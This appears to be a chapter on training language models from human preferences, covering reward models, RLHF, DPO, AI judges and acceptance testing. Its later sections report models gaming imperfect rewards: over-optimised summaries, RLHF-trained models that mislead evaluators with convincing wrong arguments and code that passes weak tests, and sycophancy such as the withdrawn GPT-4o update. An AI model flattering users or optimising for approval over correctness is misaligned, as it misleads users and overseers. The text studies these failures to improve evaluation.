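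Each doubling of the training comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons gained about three points. Doubling the model's size added about 1.8 points. On news summaries, which it had not been trained on, the larger reward model matched a reader's choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as a second reader did (66.9%).

The average doesn't show some odd weaknesses in the reward models. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher about 97% of the time, so it was sensitive to meaning. It was less reliable when an improvement made a summary shorter, scoring the improved version higher about 63% of the time by one count and 66% by another, while readers chose it 76% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I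 do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Such errors do little harm when the model is only choosing between ordinary summaries, but they matter more when a generator makes thousands of attempts, some of which could score well because of them.

### Picking the best of several outputs

The simplest use of a reward model leaves the generator alone. The program draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward:

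$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y)$$

This needs no training, but every answer costs $n$ times as much to generate. It also can't produce anything that the original model would not occasionally write. One way to measure how far the selected outputs depart from the original ones is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new outputs, where $\pi$ is an output's probability under the new procedure and $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model. For the best of $n$, it is

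$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

That gives 1.2 for 8 outputs, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Doubling the number of outputs adds at most about 0.7, so the method is mild.

Best-of-$n$ is also a good way to test a reward. When Stiennon and colleagues used it to choose summaries, readers' approval peaked at a smaller $n$, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE as the reward than with a reward model.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

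Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The model writes a summary, receives a score for it, and adjusts its probabilities so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty grows as a summary becomes more probable than it was under the starting model. It keeps the generator from producing only one kind of answer and discourages text unlike the reward model's training data. With $\beta = 0.05$, the smaller of the two final models ended at a KL divergence of 18, so the average penalty was 0.9. To offset that penalty, a summary's predicted reward had to rise by about 0.9, which corresponds to winning 71% of comparisons on the Bradley–Terry scale.

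If training worked perfectly, it would arrive at

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak reads this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and readers' preferences as the evidence. Suppose only two summaries are possible, with starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the second summary's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.64. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 0.999, and the first summary practically disappears. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the generator less varied as well as more obedient to the reward.

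Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but little afterwards, since the trained model writes only one answer per request. Training the larger summariser took about 320 GPU-days. At the same average reward, readers judged its output about as good as best-of-$n$ output, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ had.

In separate ratings, readers gave the larger trained model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written references and 20% for the model that had only imitated those references. The larger trained model's biggest improvement over the references was in covering the post's important points.

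The experiment does not show whether comparing summaries was the best use of the readers' time. The readers spent thousands of hours on the training data, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend the same time writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate. The imitation model learned instead from the weaker summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

### Direct preference optimisation

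Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the equation for $\pi^*$ gives the reward in terms of the generator's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the generator:

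$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later in training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1, with $\beta = 0.1$. The difference is 3, so the preference probability is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$ and the loss is 0.55. The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight $\beta(1 - 0.57) = 0.043$. If this moves the log-ratios to +2.1 and −1.2, the probability becomes 0.58 and the loss 0.54. The weight shrinks as the predicted probability of the reader's choice rises, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence.

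The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.55, although both answers are now less probable than at the start and the probability they lost has moved to other answers. Developers should therefore monitor the probability of the preferred answers during training, as well as the loss.

Direct preference optimisation is simple and stable enough for small teams, and Chang and colleagues used a form of it to train on preferences they had inferred from mouse and eye movements. Its weakness is that it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it keeps training on what an earlier model wrote unless the developer collects new pairs. A reward model can score the generator's current output.

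### Over-optimisation

All three methods rely on predicted approval. To test how far this prediction could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked readers to compare the results with the human-written references. Readers' approval rose as predicted with light training. With more training, predicted approval kept rising while actual approval fell, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries.

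The most extreme model, which had a KL divergence of 250, summarized a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. It wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It used much the same formula for posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate, usually ending with a plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the gist of the posts, but they were long, ugly and worded nearly alike.

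Part of the explanation is statistical. A reward is the readers' approval plus an error, so choosing the highest reward favours texts that the reward model overrates as well as texts that readers like. If approval and error are normally distributed and vary equally, half of the apparent gain from best-of-$n$ is error. Actual approval would still rise, but half as fast as predicted. For approval to fall, the errors must get worse as the generator moves away from familiar text. Stiennon and colleagues' readers had never compared summaries in this dialect, so the training data contained no evidence that people dislike it. The length of these summaries and their closing pleas also resemble the weaknesses that the researchers found in their later reward models.

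The most direct remedy is to ask readers to judge the new kind of text. For the final reward model, the researchers added more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from two summarisers that they had trained against the earlier reward model. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new comparisons contributed. The principle is still sound, because such comparisons correct the reward model most on the kind of text the generator is learning to produce.

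Developers can also stop training earlier. They save several versions of the generator during training, have readers compare each with the starting model, and keep the last one before approval levels off. This requires a few hundred judgments per version, but it measures readers' approval directly.

Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, or to subtract a penalty where their scores differ. This helps with errors that vary from one reward model to the next, but it won't remove a fault they all share. If they were all trained on the judgments of readers who favoured long answers, they will all score long answers higher.

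Korbak's thesis describes a way to train a model on human preferences without maximising a reward. Each piece of text in the original training data gets a score for how well it fits those preferences, and the model learns to imitate text conditional on the score. The developer then asks for high-scoring text. Korbak found that using preferences from the start of training tended to work better than adding them only at the end. The method should also be less prone to over-optimisation, because the model is still trained to imitate text that somebody wrote, not to find stranger text that scores higher. But the scores have to be accurate for ordinary text, and a developer who wants to change an existing model can't repeat its original training.

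### One reward or several

A generator trained on a single reward learns that one summary is better but not why. Stiennon and colleagues describe a case in which this loses a lot of information. A woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left and she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary covered more of her situation but mentioned doubts about trying on dresses that she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four readers chose the first and three chose the second.

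With one comparison, the reward model learns from whichever reader happened to get the pair. With separate ratings, it could learn that the first summary is better in coverage and the second in accuracy, and the developer could decide how to weigh them:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

For a newspaper, accuracy might get three times the weight of coverage. With a single reward, each reader decides how to weigh the two.

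Separate rewards only help if the program can predict each one. For new summaries, Pham and colleagues' predictors did nearly as well on the four dimensions as on overall quality (0.40 against 0.44). For translations, they could predict overall quality but not the dimensions, so a generator trained on those four rewards would have been learning from noise. The dimensions also overlap. One factor explained more than half of the variation in readers' answers, so adding the four rewards together may count the same general impression several times.

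A developer may not need a separate reward for everything, only for the properties that the current model gets wrong. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, offer a way to find them. They listed 13 factors, such as length, fluency and the share of invented facts, and measured how often the preferred text in a pair had more of each:

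$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which the preferred text has more of the factor, $D$ the number in which it has less, and $T$ the number of ties. For the Reddit summaries, readers' choices correlated most strongly with keeping the post's intent (0.60) and its level of formality (0.59).

The researchers asked eight models to write summaries that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, to see what the models treated as quality. GPT-4o's higher-scoring summaries were almost always longer (0.98). They also contained more words that were not in the post (0.47), although readers mildly disliked such words (−0.17). Across factors, the highest correlation between any model's ranking and the readers' was 0.29. When the models chose between existing texts instead, the highest correlation was 0.82.

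This contrast suggests that models are better at recognising what readers like than at producing it, but the two tasks are not equivalent. Shortening a summary is an easy way to worsen it on purpose, so the first task may overstate how much the models favour length in normal use. The correlations also rest on at most 13 factors. Still, Oh and colleagues improved an AI judge's accuracy on summaries by telling it which factors it was weighing differently from readers, and they used feedback from AI judges to bring generated text closer to readers' priorities.

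Rewards can also apply to part of a text. Stiennon and colleagues gave one score at the end of each summary, so if a 40-token summary contained one invented date, the low score counted against all 40 tokens. Training needed many examples to link the low scores to the dates. If readers mark the error, training can lower the probability of those tokens without penalizing the rest. Marking takes careful reading, so it is most worthwhile for long texts with local faults.

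### AI judges in place of readers

An AI judge is a language model that compares or rates texts according to written instructions. It doesn't need to be trained on comparisons, and it costs far less than paying readers. It can produce the preferences used for training, score outputs during reinforcement learning, or evaluate the finished model.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well four models agree with human readers when used as judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The models rated stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers, using the same instructions as the original human readers. The table gives their agreement with readers as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation.

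| Task | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Story engagement | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Student essays | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| News summaries, consistency | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| News summaries, fluency | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Translations | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot answers, correctness | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot answers, helpfulness | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.36 |

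Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.32 means that the judge and the readers order about 66% of pairs the same way. This agreement is modest, and it may overstate how well the judges match readers, because the researchers first removed texts on which individual readers had disagreed strongly, wherever they had the individual ratings. But tau is also low when most texts get the same high rating, so a low value for fluency doesn't necessarily mean that the judges failed to recognize it.

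The AI judges agreed more with one another than with readers. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.58 among themselves and 0.39 with readers. A panel of AI judges can therefore look reliable while its members share the same mistakes.

Other developers could copy the method that produced the better instructions. For each text that people had rated, a reasoning model wrote 16 explanations, each ending in a rating, and the program kept one whose rating matched the people's. Another model then extracted common steps and typical criticisms from the kept explanations and wrote them into a new guide. For example, it replaced "The story has some complexity" with a procedure for listing characters, events and themes and checking how well they connect. The new guide raised average agreement, although a matching rating doesn't prove that an explanation reflects how people thought.

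Training a smaller judge gave less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the explanations, and its average tau rose from 0.20 to 0.28, but its tau on story engagement fell from 0.28 to 0.05. Training on the ratings without explanations did not raise the average.

These models are no longer the newest and the figures will have changed, but the differences between tasks may last longer. In the studies of online votes and reading behaviour, one language model scored text much as people did when given descriptions of properties such as logic and expression, but another did little better than guessing at which of two chatbot answers a particular worker preferred. AI judges seem better at applying a description that many people would apply in the same way than at predicting one person's taste.

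### Calibrating a judge against readers

The safe way to use an AI judge is to have readers answer the same questions about a random part of the material. The developer can then correct the judge's estimate. Let $\bar{h}$ be the new model's win rate among readers on the shared sample, $\bar{j}_s$ its win rate with the judge on the same sample, and $\bar{j}$ its win rate with the judge on a much larger set of pairs. The corrected win rate is

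$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{j} - \bar{j}_s)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and should be larger the more closely the judge follows the readers.

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62% of 5,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the judge prefers the new model in 61% and readers prefer it in 54%, and the judge and readers agree on 70% of the pairs. The judge clearly overrates the new model, so a developer who relied on it would report 62% instead of about 54%. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected figure is 55% with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the 2.5 points from the readers alone. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.4, which gives 54.4% with a standard error of 2.3 points.

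In that case, 5,000 automatic judgments add as much information as about 65 more from readers. If the judge and the readers agreed on 90% of pairs, the combined data would be as informative as nearly 1,000 reader judgments instead of 400. The number of reader judgments saved depends almost entirely on agreement, so developers should measure it before they decide to rely on an AI judge. They should also check each type of text separately, show every pair in both orders, and compare the judge's agreement with how often two readers agree.

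An AI judge can reasonably replace readers when the developer needs to discard bad candidates, apply clear written criteria or monitor a model between reader studies. Readers should make the final decision when the difference is small, when taste matters, or when the judge comes from the same model family as one of the candidates. A judge that supplied the reward during training can't evaluate the result independently, because the generator was trained to score well with it.

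### Rubrics and automatic checks

Predicted preference is now one of several rewards that developers use to train language models. A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests. Zhang and colleagues describe how developers train reasoning models by generating many attempts and keeping those that an automatic checker accepts. For tasks without a single correct answer, a later method replaced the checker with a learned reward model. Rubric-based rewards fall between these two approaches, with an AI judge deciding which items on a written list an answer satisfies.

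| Reward | Suited to | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference | Clarity, tone and overall quality | Over-optimisation, and approval of errors that readers miss |
| Rubric | Known requirements that need some judgment | Qualities missing from the list, and mistakes by the judge |
| Automatic check | Solutions, tests, length and format | Anything about how the text reads, and gaps in the check |

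Checkable rewards have an advantage where they apply, because a wrong sum is marked wrong however confident it sounds. But they don't measure whether the explanation is clear. Rubrics can assess more qualities, but one that barely separates better outputs from worse ones, like the legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench*, would provide little signal for improving the generator.

The rewards work best together. For the newspaper's summariser, a program could reject any summary that is outside the target length or contains a number not in the article. A rubric could check whether the summary names the main event and its consequence. The reward model would then choose only among the summaries that pass. This would limit the damage it can do, because a high score from the reward model could not make up for a failed check.

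### The acceptance test

None of these rewards shows that readers will prefer the new model. To test this, the developer asks new readers to compare outputs from the old and new models on prompts that neither the generator nor the reward model was trained on.

For a fair comparison, the old and new models should each run at their own best temperature, since preference training narrows a model's probabilities and may change which temperature works best. The old model with best-of-$n$ selection is also worth including. If it does as well as the new model, the developer can weigh the extra cost per answer against the cost and risk of training.

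The developer should decide beforehand what counts as success, for example a 95% interval that lies entirely above 50%. Suppose 80 new readers each judge 10 pairs, and the new model wins 440 of the 800 comparisons, or 55%. If the answers were independent, the interval would run from 51.5% to 58.5%. With the design effect of 1.9 from the newspaper example, it runs from 50.2% to 59.8%, so the new model barely passes.

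Three additions make the result easier to interpret. Estimating the win rate at equal length, as Stiennon and colleagues did, shows whether the model has only learned to write more. Having experts check the text shows whether the model makes more serious errors. Repeating some pairs from an earlier study shows whether readers' standards have drifted. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between their imitation model and the references in most batches, and found that readers' preferences stayed roughly constant.

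If the new model fails, the developer should first check the reward model by comparing its predictions with the new readers' choices. If the predictions were accurate for the old model's text but poor for the new model's, the cause is probably over-optimisation, and the failed test provides some of the comparisons needed to correct it. Once the developer trains on those prompts, the next version must be tested on another unseen set.

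## Testing whether text rated higher is better text

A new model can pass the acceptance test and still write worse text than the old one. Over-optimisation shows up in the test because new readers dislike the result. Faults that readers like are harder to notice, such as an answer that is wrong but well argued, or one that flatters the person who asked. To find them, researchers have to compare readers' approval with some other measure of the text.

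### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made this comparison before and after training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established the right option. In the other, a Deepseek-Coder model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every benchmark test for that problem, 34 on average.

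The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they first studied how people check code and found that they write an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model during training when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with readers' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two readers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

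Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage while they did. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of a model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions.

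| Result, before and after training | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in readers' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that readers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. The last row is the false positive rate, which the researchers calculated only from questions that both versions got wrong. If a share $c$ of outputs is correct, and readers approve a share $t$ of the correct outputs and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

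$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

With half the answers correct, a rise in $f$ from 41.0% to 65.1% adds 12 points to approval by itself. Approval in that setting rose by only 6.0 points, which suggests that readers also approved fewer of the correct answers. After training, their verdicts were less accurate than chance, but a developer who saw only the approval figures would have reported an improvement.

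Less effort does not explain the errors, because readers used the full three minutes on both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Their comments suggest that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one option, while the original sometimes contradicted itself. They also suggest that the trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so readers relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its reader wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

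As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with true correctness as the reward and had readers judge 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. In question answering, the reward covered the chosen option but not the argument for it, so the arguments were often unconvincing and left readers unsure. Approval was therefore a misleading measure of improvement, since it rose under the imperfect rewards when the models had hardly improved and did not reflect most of the gain under the correctness reward.

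### The dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the question-answering model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened passages as not containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but never the passage. The question-answering model therefore rarely had enough information to determine the right answer, and the reward models could not check it, so the easiest way to earn a higher reward was to argue more persuasively. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training, the models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

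The critics then corrected the experiment that used Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1 because it can take in longer texts, gave both the generator and the reward model the full passage, and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but their follow-up only partly supports this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing passages therefore explain why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

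The critics repaired one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human readers, so we still don't know how convincing the repaired model would be in the 28% of cases where it is wrong. The fault was less severe in the programming setting, where the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real readers can't check long texts either, but their paper had not mentioned it.

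The readers' verdicts are still evidence that people can get worse at catching errors even when they try just as hard. The experiment is much weaker evidence that normal training has this effect when the generator and the reward model have the information they need. To check that they do, a developer can show an expert 50 prompts before training, exactly as the two models will receive them, and ask whether the right answer can be determined from each.

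### More time, more expertise and help with checking

A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. Readers had three minutes, and even before training they were wrong on 42.9% of two-option questions. More time would probably have helped, since the answer key came from people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results can't show how many extra minutes a study needs.

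In the programming study, even experienced readers approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs, although they could run the code and had passed a training phase. A more complete set of tests would have caught these programs, which counted as faulty because they failed the benchmark's tests. Where such tests exist, developers should use them and keep readers' time for qualities that no test covers.

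Where no complete check exists, a second program can help readers by suggesting test cases or criticising an answer, or two models can debate the answer in front of the reader. The evidence on debate is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They add that researchers have seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

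A developer who tests a checking tool on planted errors may overrate it. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of faulty output. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, the probe did little better than guessing.

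A better test uses the generator's own wrong outputs, which experts identify without a time limit. Half the readers then judge these outputs with the tool and half without it. Both groups also judge some correct outputs, so that rejecting everything does not look like success. To detect a fall in the false positive rate from 50% to 35%, the developer needs about 170 independent judgments of wrong outputs in each group.

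### Confident wording

Readers also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either uncertain or authoritative. Crowd workers marked which texts contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

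| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the versions in opposite orders. The researchers checked only about 60 texts per version, so the difference between their own 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. They also knew what the experiment was about. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% for the authoritative texts is far too large to be due to chance. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

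Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, so a model trained on readers' approval might learn to sound more certain. There is some preliminary evidence of this. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, which had been trained on preferences with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which had not. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not be the cause.

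One remedy is to ask readers about correctness separately. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of readers to mark ten types of error and a different group to give the same texts an overall rating. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source had much less effect. An overall rating alone would therefore hide many inaccuracies.

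But the workers who missed so many errors in the authoritative texts were answering a separate question about facts, and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. Their general impression of a text also influenced their answers. When the researchers showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although the mismatch didn't change whether its claims were true.

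Fact-checking therefore has to be a separate job. A developer can split a text into single claims and have someone find a source for each. Different people should give the overall ratings, because Hosking and colleagues found that having readers mark errors first made their overall scores depend more on those errors. To measure the effect of tone on its own, a developer can write the same false claim in a cautious and a confident version and count how often readers catch it in each.

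### Detail and length

Hosking and colleagues found that readers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. They also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues partly attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

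A preference for longer text is reasonable if readers want the extra information, and a bias if they would be equally impressed by padding. An experiment can tell the two apart if an editor writes three versions of each answer:

| Version | Useful facts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 80 |
| Padded | 4 | 160 |
| Detailed | 8 | 160 |

Comparing the padded version with the short one shows the effect of length with the same facts, and comparing the detailed version with the padded one shows the effect of extra facts at the same length. Suppose the padded version beats the short one in 60% of comparisons and the detailed version beats the padded one in 55%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the differences are 0.41 and 0.20, so the detailed version should beat the short one about 65% of the time, and two thirds of its advantage comes from length.

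Some of that padding may be useful, because repetition and examples can make a fact easier to absorb. The developer can check this by asking new readers questions about the four facts that all versions contain. If those who read the padded version answer no better than those who read the short one, the extra words raised the answer's ratings without helping readers learn the facts. The developer can test formatting the same way, by showing some readers plain paragraphs and others the same wording with headings and bullet points.

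### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). This was an early assessment, not based on an experiment that removed each change in turn.

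The update did well in the usual automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter more and also score better in the trial.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

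OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try new versions early. OpenAI had already admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

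### Ratings of flattering advice

Experiments have since confirmed that people rate flattering advice highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common such advice is. Eleven language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

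A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports three experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right by 1.03 points and were less willing to apologise or make amends by 0.49 points. They also rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, an increase of 9%, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

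Some of these 800 people may have been in the right, in which case feeling sure of it did no harm. The other two experiments avoid this problem by asking 1,605 people to imagine themselves in disputes where the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgments were larger, although nothing was at stake for them. Neither a more neutral tone nor saying that an AI had written the reply significantly reduced these effects, so developers can't count on changes in style or labelling to prevent them.

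Asking raters more specific questions helps. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. They rated the flattering one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07 and not significant. A single helpfulness rating would have combined these qualities and favoured the flattering chatbot.

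Readers can also recognise flattery when a study asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large effect. People would probably find it harder to notice a small change between versions of a product. It may be better to ask readers who have no stake in the conversation, just as the Reddit community had no stake in the disputes it judged.

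### Immediate ratings and later outcomes

People rate a text or conversation when it ends, but some effects appear only later. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems every other day, each with a different chatbot (flattering, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group used none. After each session, people in the flattering group reported feeling more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people in the other two chatbot groups did.

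Over the three weeks, however, the flattering group was less satisfied with its real social interactions than the neutral group (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and needs confirmation in another study, because the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The measure also covers only how people felt about their relationships, so it does not show whether the flattering chatbot's advice led to worse decisions.

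These results also raise a doubt about OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. People in the flattering group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Asking users after a month whether they like a chatbot could therefore give the same misleading answer as asking on the first day. The later question has to be about something else, such as whether they acted on the advice, how it turned out and whether they regret it.

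Observational data on later outcomes are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used social chatbots more at the start of the study also used them more at follow-up, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The indirect effects were only −0.02 to −0.03, and three were barely significant, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. People may also turn to chatbots because they are already becoming unhappy, which makes random assignment valuable here.

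Measuring delayed outcomes requires large studies. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction, a study needs roughly 390 people per group to finish, and some will drop out before then. A developer can't do this for every change. For most texts, it is easier to test readers with questions right after they read, which was enough to reveal the gap in understanding between the plain-language summaries that readers had rated alike. Follow-up over several weeks makes most sense for major releases and for personal, medical or financial advice, where people may take some time to discover that an answer they liked was bad.

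## Testing whether the answers reflect stable and shared preferences

People who rated flattering chatbots highly probably did like them, but in other studies it is less certain that ratings express preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind training on readers' answers: each reader has a preference, the question captures it, and combining the answers of readers who disagree recovers what they want. Researchers have mostly debated the third, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first two need testing first, because combining answers cannot recover preferences that readers never had.

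### Answers with no opinion behind them

Political scientists faced this problem in the 1960s. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers given two years apart correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.5, and answers given four years apart correlated almost as strongly.

This pattern would appear if some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer more or less at random, because the correlation would then stay the same however long the gap. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes, meaning replies from people who have no opinion. If opinions instead drifted steadily, the correlation would fall over time, and a two-year correlation of 0.4 would imply a four-year correlation of about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Vague questions could also keep the correlation constant, because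 someone with a firm opinion might understand them differently each time.

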